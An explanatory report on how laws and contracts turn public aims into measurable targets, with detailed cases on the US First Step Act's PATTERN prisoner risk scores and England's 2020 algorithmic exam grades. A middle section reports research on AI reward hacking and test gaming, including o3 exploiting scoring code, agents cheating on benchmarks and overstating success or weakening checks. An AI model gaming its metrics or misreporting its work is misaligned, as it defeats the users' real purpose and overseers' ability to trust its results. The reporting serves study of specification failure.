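# How statutes and procurement contracts specify objectives for public-sector AI

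## What it means to write an objective into a law or a contract

Governments use automated systems to grade students, check welfare claims, listen for gunfire and sort prisoners by risk. Some of these systems are artificial intelligence (AI) in the current sense, but many of the older ones are scoresheets or fixed rules that a computer applies. For each system, somebody first stated its purpose in a statute, a minister's instruction, a budget, a contract or the terms of a trial. Somebody, often a different person, then turned that statement into a quantity that a computer can calculate. The quantity may not match the stated purpose, but it determines how the system affects people.

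### From a purpose to a number

The First Step Act is a US prison law passed in 2018. According to the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, the main goal of the Act's prison reforms was to reduce recidivism, which means reoffending after release. The Act's rules, now in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, require the attorney general to build a system that classifies every federal prisoner as minimum, low, medium or high risk, but they don't give scores for those levels.

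The Department of Justice filled the gap by counting a person as a recidivist after a new arrest, or a return to federal prison, within three years of release, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The department's tool, PATTERN, is a scoresheet that adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history and misconduct in prison. On the scale for general reoffending, a man with 6 to 39 points is low risk and a man with 40 to 54 is medium risk, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). An eligible prisoner earns ten days of credit towards early transfer out of prison for every 30 days of approved programmes, or fifteen days if they stay at minimum or low risk on both this scale and a separate one for violence.

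The objective is the purpose that a law or contract states for the system, in this case less reoffending. The target variable is the measurable quantity that the system predicts or optimises in place of the objective, in this case arrest or return to prison within three years. Arrest is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly, because police never learn of some crimes and sometimes arrest people who committed none. The cut point is the score at which a person moves from one category to the next, in this case 40.

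A metric is a number used to judge a system or its vendor. One metric for PATTERN is how reliably people who were later arrested had scored higher than people who were not. Checking a system's predictions against what later happened is called validation. The U.S. Code (2020) requires it by defining the tool as an "objective and statistically validated method". A constraint is a limit that the system must respect, whatever it would gain by breaking it. One constraint in the Act is a list of 68 entries covering convictions that bar a prisoner from earning time credits, however low the prisoner's score.

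By the end of this sequence, the objective has changed from reducing reoffending, as Congress wanted, to predicting it. Even a perfect forecast would not by itself prevent crime. Validation cannot detect this change, because it compares the scores with the target variable and does not test whether arrest is a fair proxy for crime. The later steps are also easier to alter than the first. In April 2022 the attorney general revised the cut points for general reoffending, while the four levels in the statute stayed the same.

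### Who writes the text, and who can enforce it

Six kinds of instrument can fix one or more of these parts. The details vary by country, but the usual division of labour looks like this:

| Instrument | What it tends to fix | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Objective, constraints, duties to report | The legislature | The legislature | Courts, if somebody with a right to sue brings a case |
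| Delegated rule, made under a power in a statute | Definitions, target variable, cut points | A minister or agency | The same minister or agency, within the power | Courts, which can strike down a rule that exceeds the power |
| Ministerial direction, a minister's formal instruction to a public body | An aim or a constraint for that body | The minister | The minister, often quickly | The minister; courts, if the direction or the body's response breaks the law |
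| Budget measure, an entry for what a policy will cost or save | A metric in money | The finance ministry and cabinet; the legislature votes the funds | The government, in a later budget | The finance ministry, through the department's funding |
| Procurement contract | Metrics, target levels, penalties | The agency and the vendor | Both parties together, within procurement law | Either party; losing bidders can contest the award |
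| Pilot, a trial with limits of place or time | Scope, end date, evaluation | The legislature or agency that authorises it | The same body | Courts, where a law sets the limits; otherwise the agency itself |

The last column matters most to a prisoner or a welfare claimant. They can rely on a statute or a delegated rule in court, but generally not on a savings figure or a contract target, because they are not party to the contract and nobody promised them the saving. The savings figure in a budget measure begins as a forecast, but once a department's funding assumes the money, officials have a reason to look for the savings, and the forecast becomes a target even though nobody drafted it as one.

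Contracts have the most explicit mechanisms for setting objectives. A key performance indicator (KPI) is a metric written into a contract, usually with a target level. The UK's Procurement Act 2023 put KPIs into British procurement legislation for the first time, and the government's *Guidance: Key Performance Indicators* (2025) explains the duties. Before signing most contracts worth more than £5 million, a public authority must set and publish at least three KPIs, unless it considers KPIs an inappropriate way to measure the vendor's work. It must then assess the vendor against them at least once a year, on a scale from "good" to "inadequate". The yearly notice covers the three KPIs that the authority then considers most material, so the three can change from year to year. The authority can amend a KPI during the contract if the Act permits that change, and poor performance can be grounds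 for excluding the vendor from later work.

Many contracts add liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance that a vendor pays for missing a target. The agency then does not have to prove how much a failure cost. But the damages cover only the failures that the drafters thought to include, an example of what economists call the incompleteness of contracts.

Agencies have often left the choice of objective to the vendor. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that buying a machine-learning system, one that infers its rules from data, is a way of making policy, because whoever builds the system picks the target variable and decides how many false alarms are worth one correct detection. Their example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that Wisconsin judges saw at sentencing. Even after a case reached the state's supreme court, the courts could not establish how the software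 used a defendant's gender. Mulligan and Bamberger also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who filed open-records requests about six algorithmic programmes at 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County, supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most of the others had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or what would count as success.

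That evidence predates the current generation of AI contracts, and missing paperwork does not prove that nobody discussed the aim. But without that paperwork, outsiders could not check the system against the aim. Procurement law offers little help, since it mostly limits the right to challenge a contract to losing bidders, who have no particular interest in how the software treats defendants.

### How specifications fail

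AI researchers met the same gap between words and numbers in a purer form, because their systems optimize only a number. The best-known case appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an experiment with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player is meant to finish the course quickly. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn reward, and they used the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than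 human players.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind collected around 60 such examples in *Specification gaming* (2020). They point out that the learning algorithm works as it should in these cases, and the fault is in the task it was given. A stronger algorithm can make the problem worse because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

A specification failure, in the sense that also fits a law or a contract, occurs when a system meets its stated objective or metric while defeating the purpose behind it. Five kinds recur:

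- Wrong proxy: the measured quantity is a poor stand-in from the start. Researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one rewarded the height of the red block's underside, and the arm flipped the block over.
- Gaming of the metric: somebody or something raises the number without doing the work. OpenAI's model o3, asked to write a fast program, dug out the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned that, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) documents.
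- Missing constraint: the text leaves out a limit that everyone took for granted. The CoastRunners boat could ram its rivals and still come out ahead on points.
- Use outside the conditions of design: the system meets cases unlike those its makers had in mind. Models that learned to spot pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the scan did much worse on unfamiliar scans, an example that Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, takes from a medical study of 2018.
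- One-sided error counting: the metric records one kind of mistake and ignores the opposite kind. A fraud detector that flags every claim catches every fraud, so a metric that counts only missed frauds gives it full marks.

The kinds overlap. The boat's score was both a wrong proxy and a gamed one, and a lawyer might call the flipped block a missing condition. The labels are still useful because the kinds need different remedies. A better proxy, for example, does not help a system that someone has moved to a setting it was never built for.

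Two older observations from social science explain why a metric that starts out sound can later fail. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, noticed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The general version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more that reliance distorts the process the indicator was supposed to monitor. His example in 1976 was the school test. Under ordinary teaching, scores reflect learning because learning is the main way to raise them. Once scores become the goal, there is reason to raise them in other ways too, which makes them a poorer measure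 of learning and also makes the teaching worse.

Both "laws" are tendencies. OpenAI noted that imperfect proxies often work well. How unreliable a target becomes depends on how much is at stake and how many ways there are to change the number without changing what it is meant to measure.

### Current models still do it

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on vast amounts of text that generates language in answer to prompts. Unlike the boat, which had no concept of a race, an LLM usually has some grasp of what its users want. METR, a group that tests AI systems, found that this did not stop the LLM o3 from cheating. When METR's staff asked o3 whether the trick with the precomputed answer fitted the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. Instructions not to cheat barely helped. In Rogero's copy of METR's figures, o3 planned to cheat on one task in 80 percent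 of runs with no warning, in 80 percent after "Please do not cheat", and in 70 percent after "Please do not reward hack". Each prompt was run 20 times, so the drop from 80 to 70 percent is a difference of two runs.

Newer models do no better as a group. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine current AI agents (LLMs that can use software tools) difficult assignments in ten fields and planted a way to cheat in most of them. In one, the agent must work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, but data attached to the image points to a file with the coordinates. The agent may notice the pointer, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7. During a protein-design task, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs,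 then opened them with its next command. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt could lower the rates substantially but did not eliminate cheating.

These rates apply when an agent is tempted to cheat, so they don't measure the share of everyday work it fakes. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which judged that nearly 2 percent contained severe cases of overstating success or weakening checks. Rogero also reports mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often, though they cheat in more sophisticated ways.

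METR found that o3 reward hacked more than 43 times as often on a set of tasks where it could see the entire scoring function as on another set. METR gives that visibility as one possible reason, along with harder tasks and different software around the model. A vendor can always see the scoring function because it is in the contract the vendor signed. In the older public-sector systems, the software is a fixed formula that cannot look for loopholes, so any gaming has to come from the vendor, the officials who run the system, or the people it scores.

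### Review, audit and sunset clauses

Since nobody can draft a perfect target, legislators and contract writers often add clauses to catch mistakes later. A review clause requires someone to evaluate a system and report at set times. An audit clause allows or requires an examination of the system by someone other than its operator or vendor. A sunset clause ends a power, rule or duty on a set date unless somebody renews it.

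The First Step Act has a review clause that requires the Department of Justice to review and validate its risk tool every year, and an audit clause that requires GAO to assess how the department and its prison service carry out the Act. The Act also set up an independent committee of experts, ordered it to report to Congress within two years, and dissolved it two years after the release of the risk system.

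The effect of a sunset clause depends on what expires. An agency whose power expires has to stop or ask for permission again, but if only its duty to report expires, the system keeps running without the reports. The Act's requirement for an annual report to Congress expired in 2025. GAO found that the department had not yet been able to cover everything the report was meant to contain, partly because too little time had passed to establish recidivism rates, and recommended that Congress consider extending the requirement.

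### The nine cases

The following cases come from education, welfare, policing and prisons, and the last covers the terms under which governments buy language models. They were chosen because each has a legal text with a stated aim or target and a public record of how it was applied, and because together they cover all six instruments in the table. The language-model terms have the shortest record, but they are included because they govern what governments are buying now.

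Selecting cases that have a public record favours failures. A system that harms people or wastes money ends up before a court, an auditor or a commission of inquiry, and those bodies publish the contracts, emails and test results needed to study it. A system that works leaves only a purchase order and perhaps a press release. Nine cases is also a tiny sample, given that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) used a 2023 dataset of more than 600 state contracts in the United States alone, with a median value of about $1 million. The proportion of failures among the nine therefore can't be used to estimate the proportion among all public-sector systems. Broader work has begun. In *From Policy to Practice*, Cusenza (2025) systematically examines publicly available state contracts for AI systems to find out whether procurement provides the control over government AI that scholars and policymakers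 expect.

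## The First Step Act and the scoring of federal prisoners

In August 2025, US federal prisons held about 142,000 people. The First Step Act requires the Federal Bureau of Prisons to estimate how likely each of them is to reoffend, and the estimate affects when they can leave. Congress specified some parts of this system and left others to the Department of Justice, including most of what determines a prisoner's risk level.

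### What Congress fixed and what it left open

The Bureau must assess every prisoner on arrival and assign one of the four risk levels. At least once a year, it must reassess prisoners who are successfully taking part in programmes, and it must do so more often for those at medium or high risk with less than five years left to serve. The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) lists what the Act's yearly review must cover. The review must check that assessments rest on signs of progress or regression that can reasonably be expected to change in prison. It must also compare reoffending among similarly classified prisoners from different demographic groups and look for unwarranted disparities, which the Act requires to be reduced as far as possible.

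Congress let the department choose the statistical model, as well as the definition of recidivism and the cut points. The Act's official text on GovInfo also allowed the attorney general to use existing tools. The department decided to build its own but had little time. The Act allowed 210 days from December 2018, a government shutdown used up part of that, and the National Institute of Justice didn't hire its three developers until April 2019. They released the first version of PATTERN in July.

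The developers revised the tool after advice from the public and from the Independent Review Committee, the expert committee that the Act set up. They dropped age at first arrest and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily, two factors that critics believed would widen racial disparities. They added others that a prisoner could change, such as the time since the last misconduct report. The Bureau began scoring people with the revised version, PATTERN 1.2, in January 2020. If the committee's two-year term began with the release of the July 2019 version, the committee ended in July 2021.

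### How a score adds up

The developers worked from records of about 223,000 people who left federal prison between fiscal years 2009 and 2015. They fitted a model to the earlier releases using boosted regression, a form of machine learning that improves a prediction through many small corrections, and tested it on the later ones. They then converted the model's results into whole-number points, which the Bureau can add up on paper to score a prisoner without running the model. For the men's general scale, for instance, the model gave a weight of 0.07 to each step between six age bands, so each step became seven points.

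The current version, PATTERN 1.3, draws on 15 factors. It has separate scales for men and women, and for each sex one scale for general recidivism and one for violence. The general scale predicts recidivism as the department defines it, leaving out traffic offences other than driving drunk or drugged. The violence scale predicts an arrest for a suspected act of violence. A prisoner's overall level is the higher of the two results. The men's general scale uses 14 of the factors:

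| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | 0 (over 60) to 35 (under 26) |
| Criminal history points, a measure also used in federal sentencing | 0 to 40 |
| Past escapes | 0 to 9 |
| Past violence | 0 to 7 |
| Current conviction for a violent offence | 0 or 5 |
| Sex-offence conviction | 0 or 2 |
| Misconduct in prison (three factors) | 0 to 9 |
| Refusing to pay restitution or support for dependants | 0 or 2 |
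| Education | −2 to 0 |
| Drug treatment, or no need for it | −6 to 0 |
| Programmes completed | −12 to 0 |
| Work programmes completed | −2 to 0 |

The total score runs from −22 to 109. Scores up to 5 are minimum risk, 6 to 39 low, 40 to 54 medium, and 55 or more high.

A hypothetical prisoner is 29, with a high-school diploma, eight criminal history points, an untreated drug problem and no record of violence, escape or misconduct. He has completed two programmes that count towards the score. He gets 28 points for his age and 24 for his criminal history, and loses 2 for the diploma and 6 for the programmes. His score is 44, which is medium risk. At his first assessment after he turns 30, his age points drop from 28 to 21. If nothing else has changed, he scores 37, which is low risk.

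GAO points out that a man of 26 will be at least low risk because of his age alone. He gets 28 points for age in the table, and the largest possible deduction is 22, which leaves him at 6, where low risk begins. So no man under 30 can reach minimum risk on this scale, however he behaves and however many courses he finishes.

The First Step Act was meant to make prisoners' risk scores reflect their progress, but much of the fall in scores comes from ageing. The National Institute of Justice calculated in its 2024 report that ageing accounted for 32 percent of the average fall in men's scores between first and last assessment on the general scale, and 47 percent on the violence scale. The rest came from other factors, so prisoners can change their scores. Those whose risk level fell also reoffended less. Among men, 36 percent of them counted as recidivists within three years, compared with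 47 percent of those who stayed at the same level. This does not prove that programmes caused the difference, because men who complete courses and avoid trouble may differ from the rest in other ways.

By August 2025 the Bureau had approved 48 recidivism-reduction programmes and 73 other activities, but only eleven of these 121 lowered a risk score. Yet one day's work for the federal prison industries counts as a completed work programme.

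### What depends on the level

People scored at minimum or low risk can earn extra credits, and GAO's audit shows that the cut point between low and medium risk can also determine whether people get to use their credits. People at medium or high risk can earn credits, but to use them they have to petition the warden. The warden must find that they are not a danger to the community, are unlikely to reoffend and have tried in good faith to lower their risk. The Bureau's own policy also requires at least three years of clear conduct. At the end of 2024 the Bureau held about 25,000 people at medium or high risk who were eligible to earn credits. Between February 2023 and February 2025 it received 304 petitions and approved 36, all from people at medium risk.

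Officials also used the scores outside the credit system. In March 2020, as Covid-19 reached the prisons, Attorney General William Barr told the Bureau to move more people to home confinement. His memo listed several considerations, including age and medical vulnerability, and withheld priority from anyone whose PATTERN level was above minimum. The tool had been in use for about two months, and nobody had designed it to weigh the risk of arrest over three years against the immediate risk of infection. Few men qualified, and the share differed by race. When researchers later applied version 1.3 to men released in fiscal 2019, 20 percent of white men and 4 percent of Black men were at minimum risk on the general scale at their last assessment. In its contribution to the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review*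 (2022), the American Civil Liberties Union points to an April 2020 coalition letter about this use of the tool.

### The errors in the first version

The yearly review soon uncovered mistakes. In August 2020 the National Institute of Justice hired two new consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, who rechecked the developers' data and code. They found wrong point values for three items in the published scoresheets, and a wrong boundary between minimum and low risk for men. They also found mistakes in the data behind the model. The developers had used people's age at release, while the Bureau scored them on their age at assessment. The developers had also counted joining a programme as completing it, and each day of work in the prison industries as a separate work programme.

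After the consultants corrected the data, 37 of the 60 weights changed. The consultants applied the new weights to everyone in federal prison on 28 November 2020, and 5,130 men, or 4.2 percent, crossed the line between low and medium risk. The old weights had placed 2,337 of them too low and 2,793 too high. The Institute put off the validation until it had a corrected tool, so the first annual review contained no validation.

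A second problem affected more people. Until August 2021, prison staff filled in the reassessment forms by hand. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* recalculated everyone's level by computer and found that more than 20 percent did not match the level on file. Staff had entered only the final level in the computer system, so the researchers had to check a sample of paper forms to find the cause. The Bureau has since automated the scoring. A validation would not have exposed this problem, because validations rebuild each score from the Bureau's database and ignore the level staff assigned at the time.

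The corrected version, 1.3, took effect in spring 2022. The department had delayed the new weights to consult the Independent Review Committee and others, but if the committee's term is counted from July 2019, it had ended about nine months before the attorney general adopted the weights.

### How well the scores predict arrest

The main metric in the validations is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who counted as a recidivist within three years of release had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. PATTERN 1.3 had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.79 in the first validation, which the researchers class as strong prediction, and it has stayed close to that since.

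Recidivism also rose with the assigned risk level. Among men released in fiscal 2019, 10 percent of those rated minimum risk counted as recidivists within three years, compared with 31 percent at low, 59 percent at medium and 78 percent at high.

But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether 40 is a sensible place to draw a line. Judging that requires looking at the people on either side. Of the 2019 men whom the general scale put at medium or high risk, 68 percent later counted as recidivists. The violence scale did worse, as only 32 percent of the men it put at medium or high risk were later arrested for violence. Violent arrests are harder to predict because they are much rarer, yet a medium result on this scale alone keeps a prisoner out of the lower-risk group.

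The AUC also does not measure whether a score means the same thing for everyone. The researchers tested this by comparing people of different races who had the same score. The table gives the gap in their recidivism rates, in percentage points, on the general scales. A figure of 5 means that Black people were 5 points less likely to count as recidivists than white people with the same score, so the tool overstated their risk relative to that of white people.

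| Report | Fiscal year of release | People in the sample | AUC | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Validation postponed | – | – | – | – |
| December 2021 | 2014–15 | 74,375 | 0.75–0.79 for all three samples | 0.5 (not statistically significant) | 5.8 |
| December 2021 | 2016 | 42,353 | as above | 2.1 | 7.1 |
| December 2021 | 2017 | 38,333 | as above | 3.0 | 6.4 |
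| March 2023 | 2018 | 37,874 | 0.76–0.78 | 5.0 | 6.9 |
| August 2024 | 2019 | 40,293 | 0.75–0.78 | 6.6 | 7.9 |

For Black men, the gap has widened with every group tested. These figures are averages over all scores, and the gap can be larger at the cutoffs between risk levels, where it matters most. In the 2014–15 group, at the cutoff between low and medium risk for women, about 54 percent of white women reoffended, compared with about 44 percent of Black and Hispanic women.

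Subtracting a few points from every Black prisoner's score, even if it were lawful, would not correct all the errors. The violence scale, unlike the general scale, understated Black men's risk, by 5 points in the 2019 group. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely to reoffend than their general scores implied. The National Institute of Justice suggests that missing records may be part of the reason, since tribal reservations reportedly did not have to report arrests to the national system until recently.

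It is also mathematically impossible for an imperfect score to have the same error rates on every measure for two groups that reoffend at different rates. The 2019 figures for men on the general scale show this. Among men rated medium or high risk, similar shares reoffended, 72 percent of white men and 66 percent of Black men. But among men who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 19 percent of white men and 41 percent of Black men as medium or high risk. The Act requires the attorney general to reduce unwarranted disparities but does not specify which of these two comparisons to use.

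### Moving the line in 2022

The attorney general's April 2022 revision raised the boundary between low and medium risk on both general scales. For women, medium risk now begins at 39 points instead of 35. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), the department wanted to let more people earn the extra credits and to reduce racial disparities, while still protecting public safety.

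Under the new line, the tool produced fewer false alarms but missed more recidivists. Researchers sorted the men released in 2017 by the old line and those released in 2018 by the new one. Among Black men who did not reoffend, the share rated medium or high risk was 50 percent under the old line and 39 percent under the new one. For white men, it was 24 and 19 percent. Among Black men who did reoffend, the share rated minimum or low risk rose from 14 to 22 percent, and among white men from 28 to 38 percent. The 2017 and 2018 groups are different people, so the new line may not account for the whole change, but the tool ranked both groups about equally well.

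The attorney general's choice of cutoff depended on how many extra arrests were worth accepting so that fewer people who would have stayed out of trouble were held back. Congress gave no figure for that trade-off, and no statistical test could have determined one. The department also acknowledged that the new cutoff would not correct the over-prediction, because it left the scores unchanged.

### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

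All of these tests use arrest or a return to federal prison as the measure of reoffending. In its statement to the National Institute of Justice, the ACLU objected that arrests reflect where and how police work more reliably than they reflect crime, citing studies of racial discrimination in traffic stops and searches. It added that many arrests never lead to a conviction. It also objected to counting returns to prison for technical violations, which are breaches of release conditions that need not involve a new crime. Officers watch people on supervised release closely and so find more of these breaches.

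If the ACLU is right, the validations probably understate the over-prediction for Black prisoners. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, a Black group with the same arrest rate as a white group would have a lower rate of offending. The true over-prediction would then be larger than the 6.6 points in the 2024 report.

According to the ACLU, the department defended its definition in 2020 by saying that it lacked the data to count only convictions, and that other federal agencies use similar definitions, which makes rates comparable. A more substantive argument is that counting only convictions would add some errors while removing others. Some people who commit crimes are arrested but never convicted, because a witness stays away or a prosecutor drops the case. Convictions also take time, so a three-year window would record some late cases as successes.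 Prosecutors and courts can be biased, as police can. Nobody can say whether a conviction measure would add more errors than it removed until someone runs both measures on the same people.

The Bureau is not yet close to making that comparison. In September 2023 it announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a reconviction measure. More than two years later, GAO reported that it was too soon to tell whether the Bureau could collect and use the data. The ACLU's other suggestion looks easier, since the Bureau should already know why each person came back to prison. It could leave out returns for technical violations and publish how much the results change.

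### Credits without programmes

The department also replaced the condition for earning the reward. The Act grants credit for "successful participation" in programmes or activities, but the Bureau awards it for time in what it calls earning status. As GAO explains, eligible prisoners enter earning status once they have arrived at their assigned prison and completed the questionnaires about their needs. They lose it if they decline a recommended programme, go into disciplinary segregation, refuse to take part in the scheme for paying court debts, or leave the prison for a full day or more. Prisoners who do none of these things keep earning credit even if they never attend a programme.

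The Bureau did this because prisons have waiting lists, lockdowns and too few staff, and its regulations say that prisoners should not lose credit when a programme is unavailable. Under a strict reading of the Act, prisoners would have been penalised for the Bureau's own shortages. But the credit no longer measures what Congress meant to reward. Prisoners still have a reason to accept a programme when staff offer one, because refusing stops the credits, though they have little reason to finish it unless it is one of the eleven that lower a score. Some staff at one of the four prisons that GAO visited misunderstood the rule and said that credits depended on hours of coursework.

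The programmes are the part of the Act that is supposed to reduce reoffending, but GAO found that few prisoners were able to complete them. By September 2025 the Bureau had finished evaluating two of its 48 recidivism-reduction programmes. The first evaluation covered an anger management course. Among people who later went back to prison, those who had completed the course typically returned after 20 months, and the others after 17. The evaluators did not say whether chance could explain the difference. The second evaluation covered the prison industries, and the Bureau rejected its results. GAO also found the Bureau's participation records inaccurate, which makes it hard to check how many people earn credits without taking part.

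### A reporting duty that ended too soon

Congress required the attorney general to report each year from December 2020 on recidivism after release, which programmes worked and how much money the Act had saved. The Bureau first released people early based on credits in January 2022, and it kept revising the risk tool, the needs assessment and the credit calculation until January 2023. The department therefore regards people released in fiscal 2023 as the first fair test. A three-year follow-up of that group cannot finish until 2026 at the earliest, after the reporting requirement expired in 2025.

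The department chose the three-year window and did not have to wait for it to end before reporting any results. The Institute's last two validations already include results after one and two years. One-year figures for people released in fiscal 2023 could have been available by late 2024, while the duty was still in force. The June 2024 report gave overall recidivism rates, but GAO noted that it did not break them down by risk level, the comparison that would test the scoring.

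The duty to validate the tool has no such end date, but the reports have come further apart, with 15 months between the second and third and 17 months between the third and fourth. In January 2026, GAO still identified the August 2024 report as the latest. That report covers people who left prison by September 2019, four months before the Bureau first used PATTERN, so every score in the published validations was reconstructed. According to the National Institute of Justice, the next group, released in fiscal 2020, will be the first to include people the Bureau itself had scored. Their results will be hard to interpret because the pandemic changed who was released early and how often police made arrests.

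## England's 2020 exam grades and the order to match earlier years

In England in 2020, a minister set the target for exam grades in one sentence of a letter, whereas Congress had let the Department of Justice decide what PATTERN would predict. Pupils in England normally take GCSE exams at 16 and A-levels at 18, and universities offer most school-leavers a place on condition that they get certain A-level grades. On 18 March 2020, as schools closed because of Covid-19, the government cancelled that summer's exams. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, had less than five months to produce grades for more than a million pupils. Ofqual used a statistical model made of fixed formulas, with no machine learning, and abandoned the resulting grades four days after A-level pupils received them.

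### The Act and the letter

The *Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009* gives Ofqual five objectives. Qualifications must reliably indicate knowledge, skills and understanding, and must indicate a consistent level of attainment from year to year. A similar objective covers assessment arrangements. Ofqual must also promote public confidence in qualifications, promote awareness of them, and see that exam boards provide them efficiently. The Act does not rank these objectives. Section 129(6) adds that Ofqual must "have regard to" any government policy that the education secretary directs it to consider. This is weaker than a duty to obey, because a regulator can still depart from the policy for good reason.

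The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, used this power on 31 March in his *Direction under s 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act* (2020). He wanted pupils to receive calculated results based on their schools' judgements of their ability, supplemented by other evidence. He also wanted Ofqual to ensure, "as far as is possible", that standards held and that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years".

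Those two requests conflict if schools judge generously. The second, to match the spread of grades in earlier years, is also narrower than the Act's requirement of a consistent standard, which produces the same spread only when one year's pupils are about as able as the last. But a regulator can calculate and check a spread of grades, which it cannot do with a school's judgement of a pupil's ability.

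Ofqual consulted on five aims for the model and adopted them with small changes. The first was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020) then required the exam boards, which issue the grades, to use a single method.

### How the model set a grade

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method in full. Teachers estimated the grade each pupil would most likely have got, then ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual wanted the ranking because people compare two pupils more reliably than they judge one pupil against an abstract standard. In groups of ordinary size, the exam boards used the ranking and ignored the estimated grades.

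The number of grades of each kind came from a forecast for the school. For A-levels, the boards took the school's results in that subject from 2017 to 2019 and adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in their GCSEs than earlier pupils had. The formula is:

Pₖⱼ = cₖⱼ + rⱼ (qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

- k is a grade, and j is a school.
- Pₖⱼ is the forecast share of this year's pupils at school j who get grade k or better.
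- cₖⱼ is the share of the school's past pupils who got grade k or better.
- qₖⱼ is the share of this year's pupils who would get grade k or better if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar GCSE results.
- pₖⱼ is the same calculation for the school's past pupils.
- rⱼ is the share of pupils whose GCSE results the boards could trace. They worked it out separately for past and current pupils and used the lower figure.

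To calculate q and p, the boards divided pupils nationally into ten bands by average GCSE score and counted how many in each band later got each A-level grade. They then assigned the forecast grades in the order of the teacher's ranking, so if the forecast included two As, the top two pupils got them.

In the last step, the exam boards gave every pupil a notional mark, on a scale with 100 marks to a grade, and moved the national grade boundaries until the results in each large subject came close to a national forecast. This could move pupils near a boundary up or down a grade.

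Ofqual used a different rule for small groups, because a forecast for a handful of pupils is mostly noise. It measured a group's size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the past entry, an average that stays close to the smaller number. If the mean was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades; if it was above 15, they received the forecast grades; in between, the exam boards blended the two. For example, a group of eight with 24 past pupils has a harmonic mean of 12, which gives the teachers' grades 30 percent of the weight.

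### A class of 20

Suppose a school has entered 60 pupils for a subject over three years. None got an A or A*. Six got a B, 18 a C, 21 a D, 12 an E and three a U, which is a fail. The exam boards can trace GCSE results for 54 of the 60, all in the sixth band from the top. This year's class has 20 pupils, all with GCSE results on record. Nineteen are in the sixth band, and one, Ruth, is in the top band. Her teacher estimates an A* and ranks her first.

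With 20 pupils now and 60 in the past, the harmonic mean is 30, so the forecast decides. The lower of 54/60 and 20/20 is 0.9, which is r. An example table in Ofqual's report supplies the national figures: 36.1 percent of pupils in the top band got an A* and 78.6 percent an A or better, against 0.2 and 3.8 percent in the sixth band. Applying the formula gives these results, in percentages rounded to one decimal place:

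| Grade or better | c | p | q | P | P × 20 pupils | Pupils at this grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 13.5 | 2.7 | 2 |
| C | 40 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 42.4 | 8.5 | 5 |
| D | 75 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 15.2 | 7 |
| E | 95 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 19.0 | 4 |
| U | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 1 |

Ruth gets an A. Nationally, more than a third of pupils with her GCSE results get an A*, but in a class of 20 her chance adds only about a third of an A* to the forecast, which rounds down to zero. The national adjustment is unlikely to help, since her notional mark is about half a grade below the A* boundary. If one of the 60 earlier pupils had got an A*, the forecast would have rounded up to one A*, and Ruth would have got it.

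Ruth's GCSE results raised the forecast for the class, not for her individually, and the best grade went to the pupil ranked first. If the teacher had ranked Ruth second, the pupil above her would have received the A and she would have received a B. The pupil ranked last failed because three pupils in earlier years had failed, whatever grade the teacher had estimated.

### The results in August

Teachers' estimated grades were much higher than any recent year's results. They would have put 37.7 percent of A-level entries at A or A*, compared with 25.2 percent in 2019. The model brought this down to 27.6 percent. Of 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1 percent were lower than the teacher's estimate, 58.7 percent matched it and 2.2 percent were higher. Most reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 grades fell by two or more.

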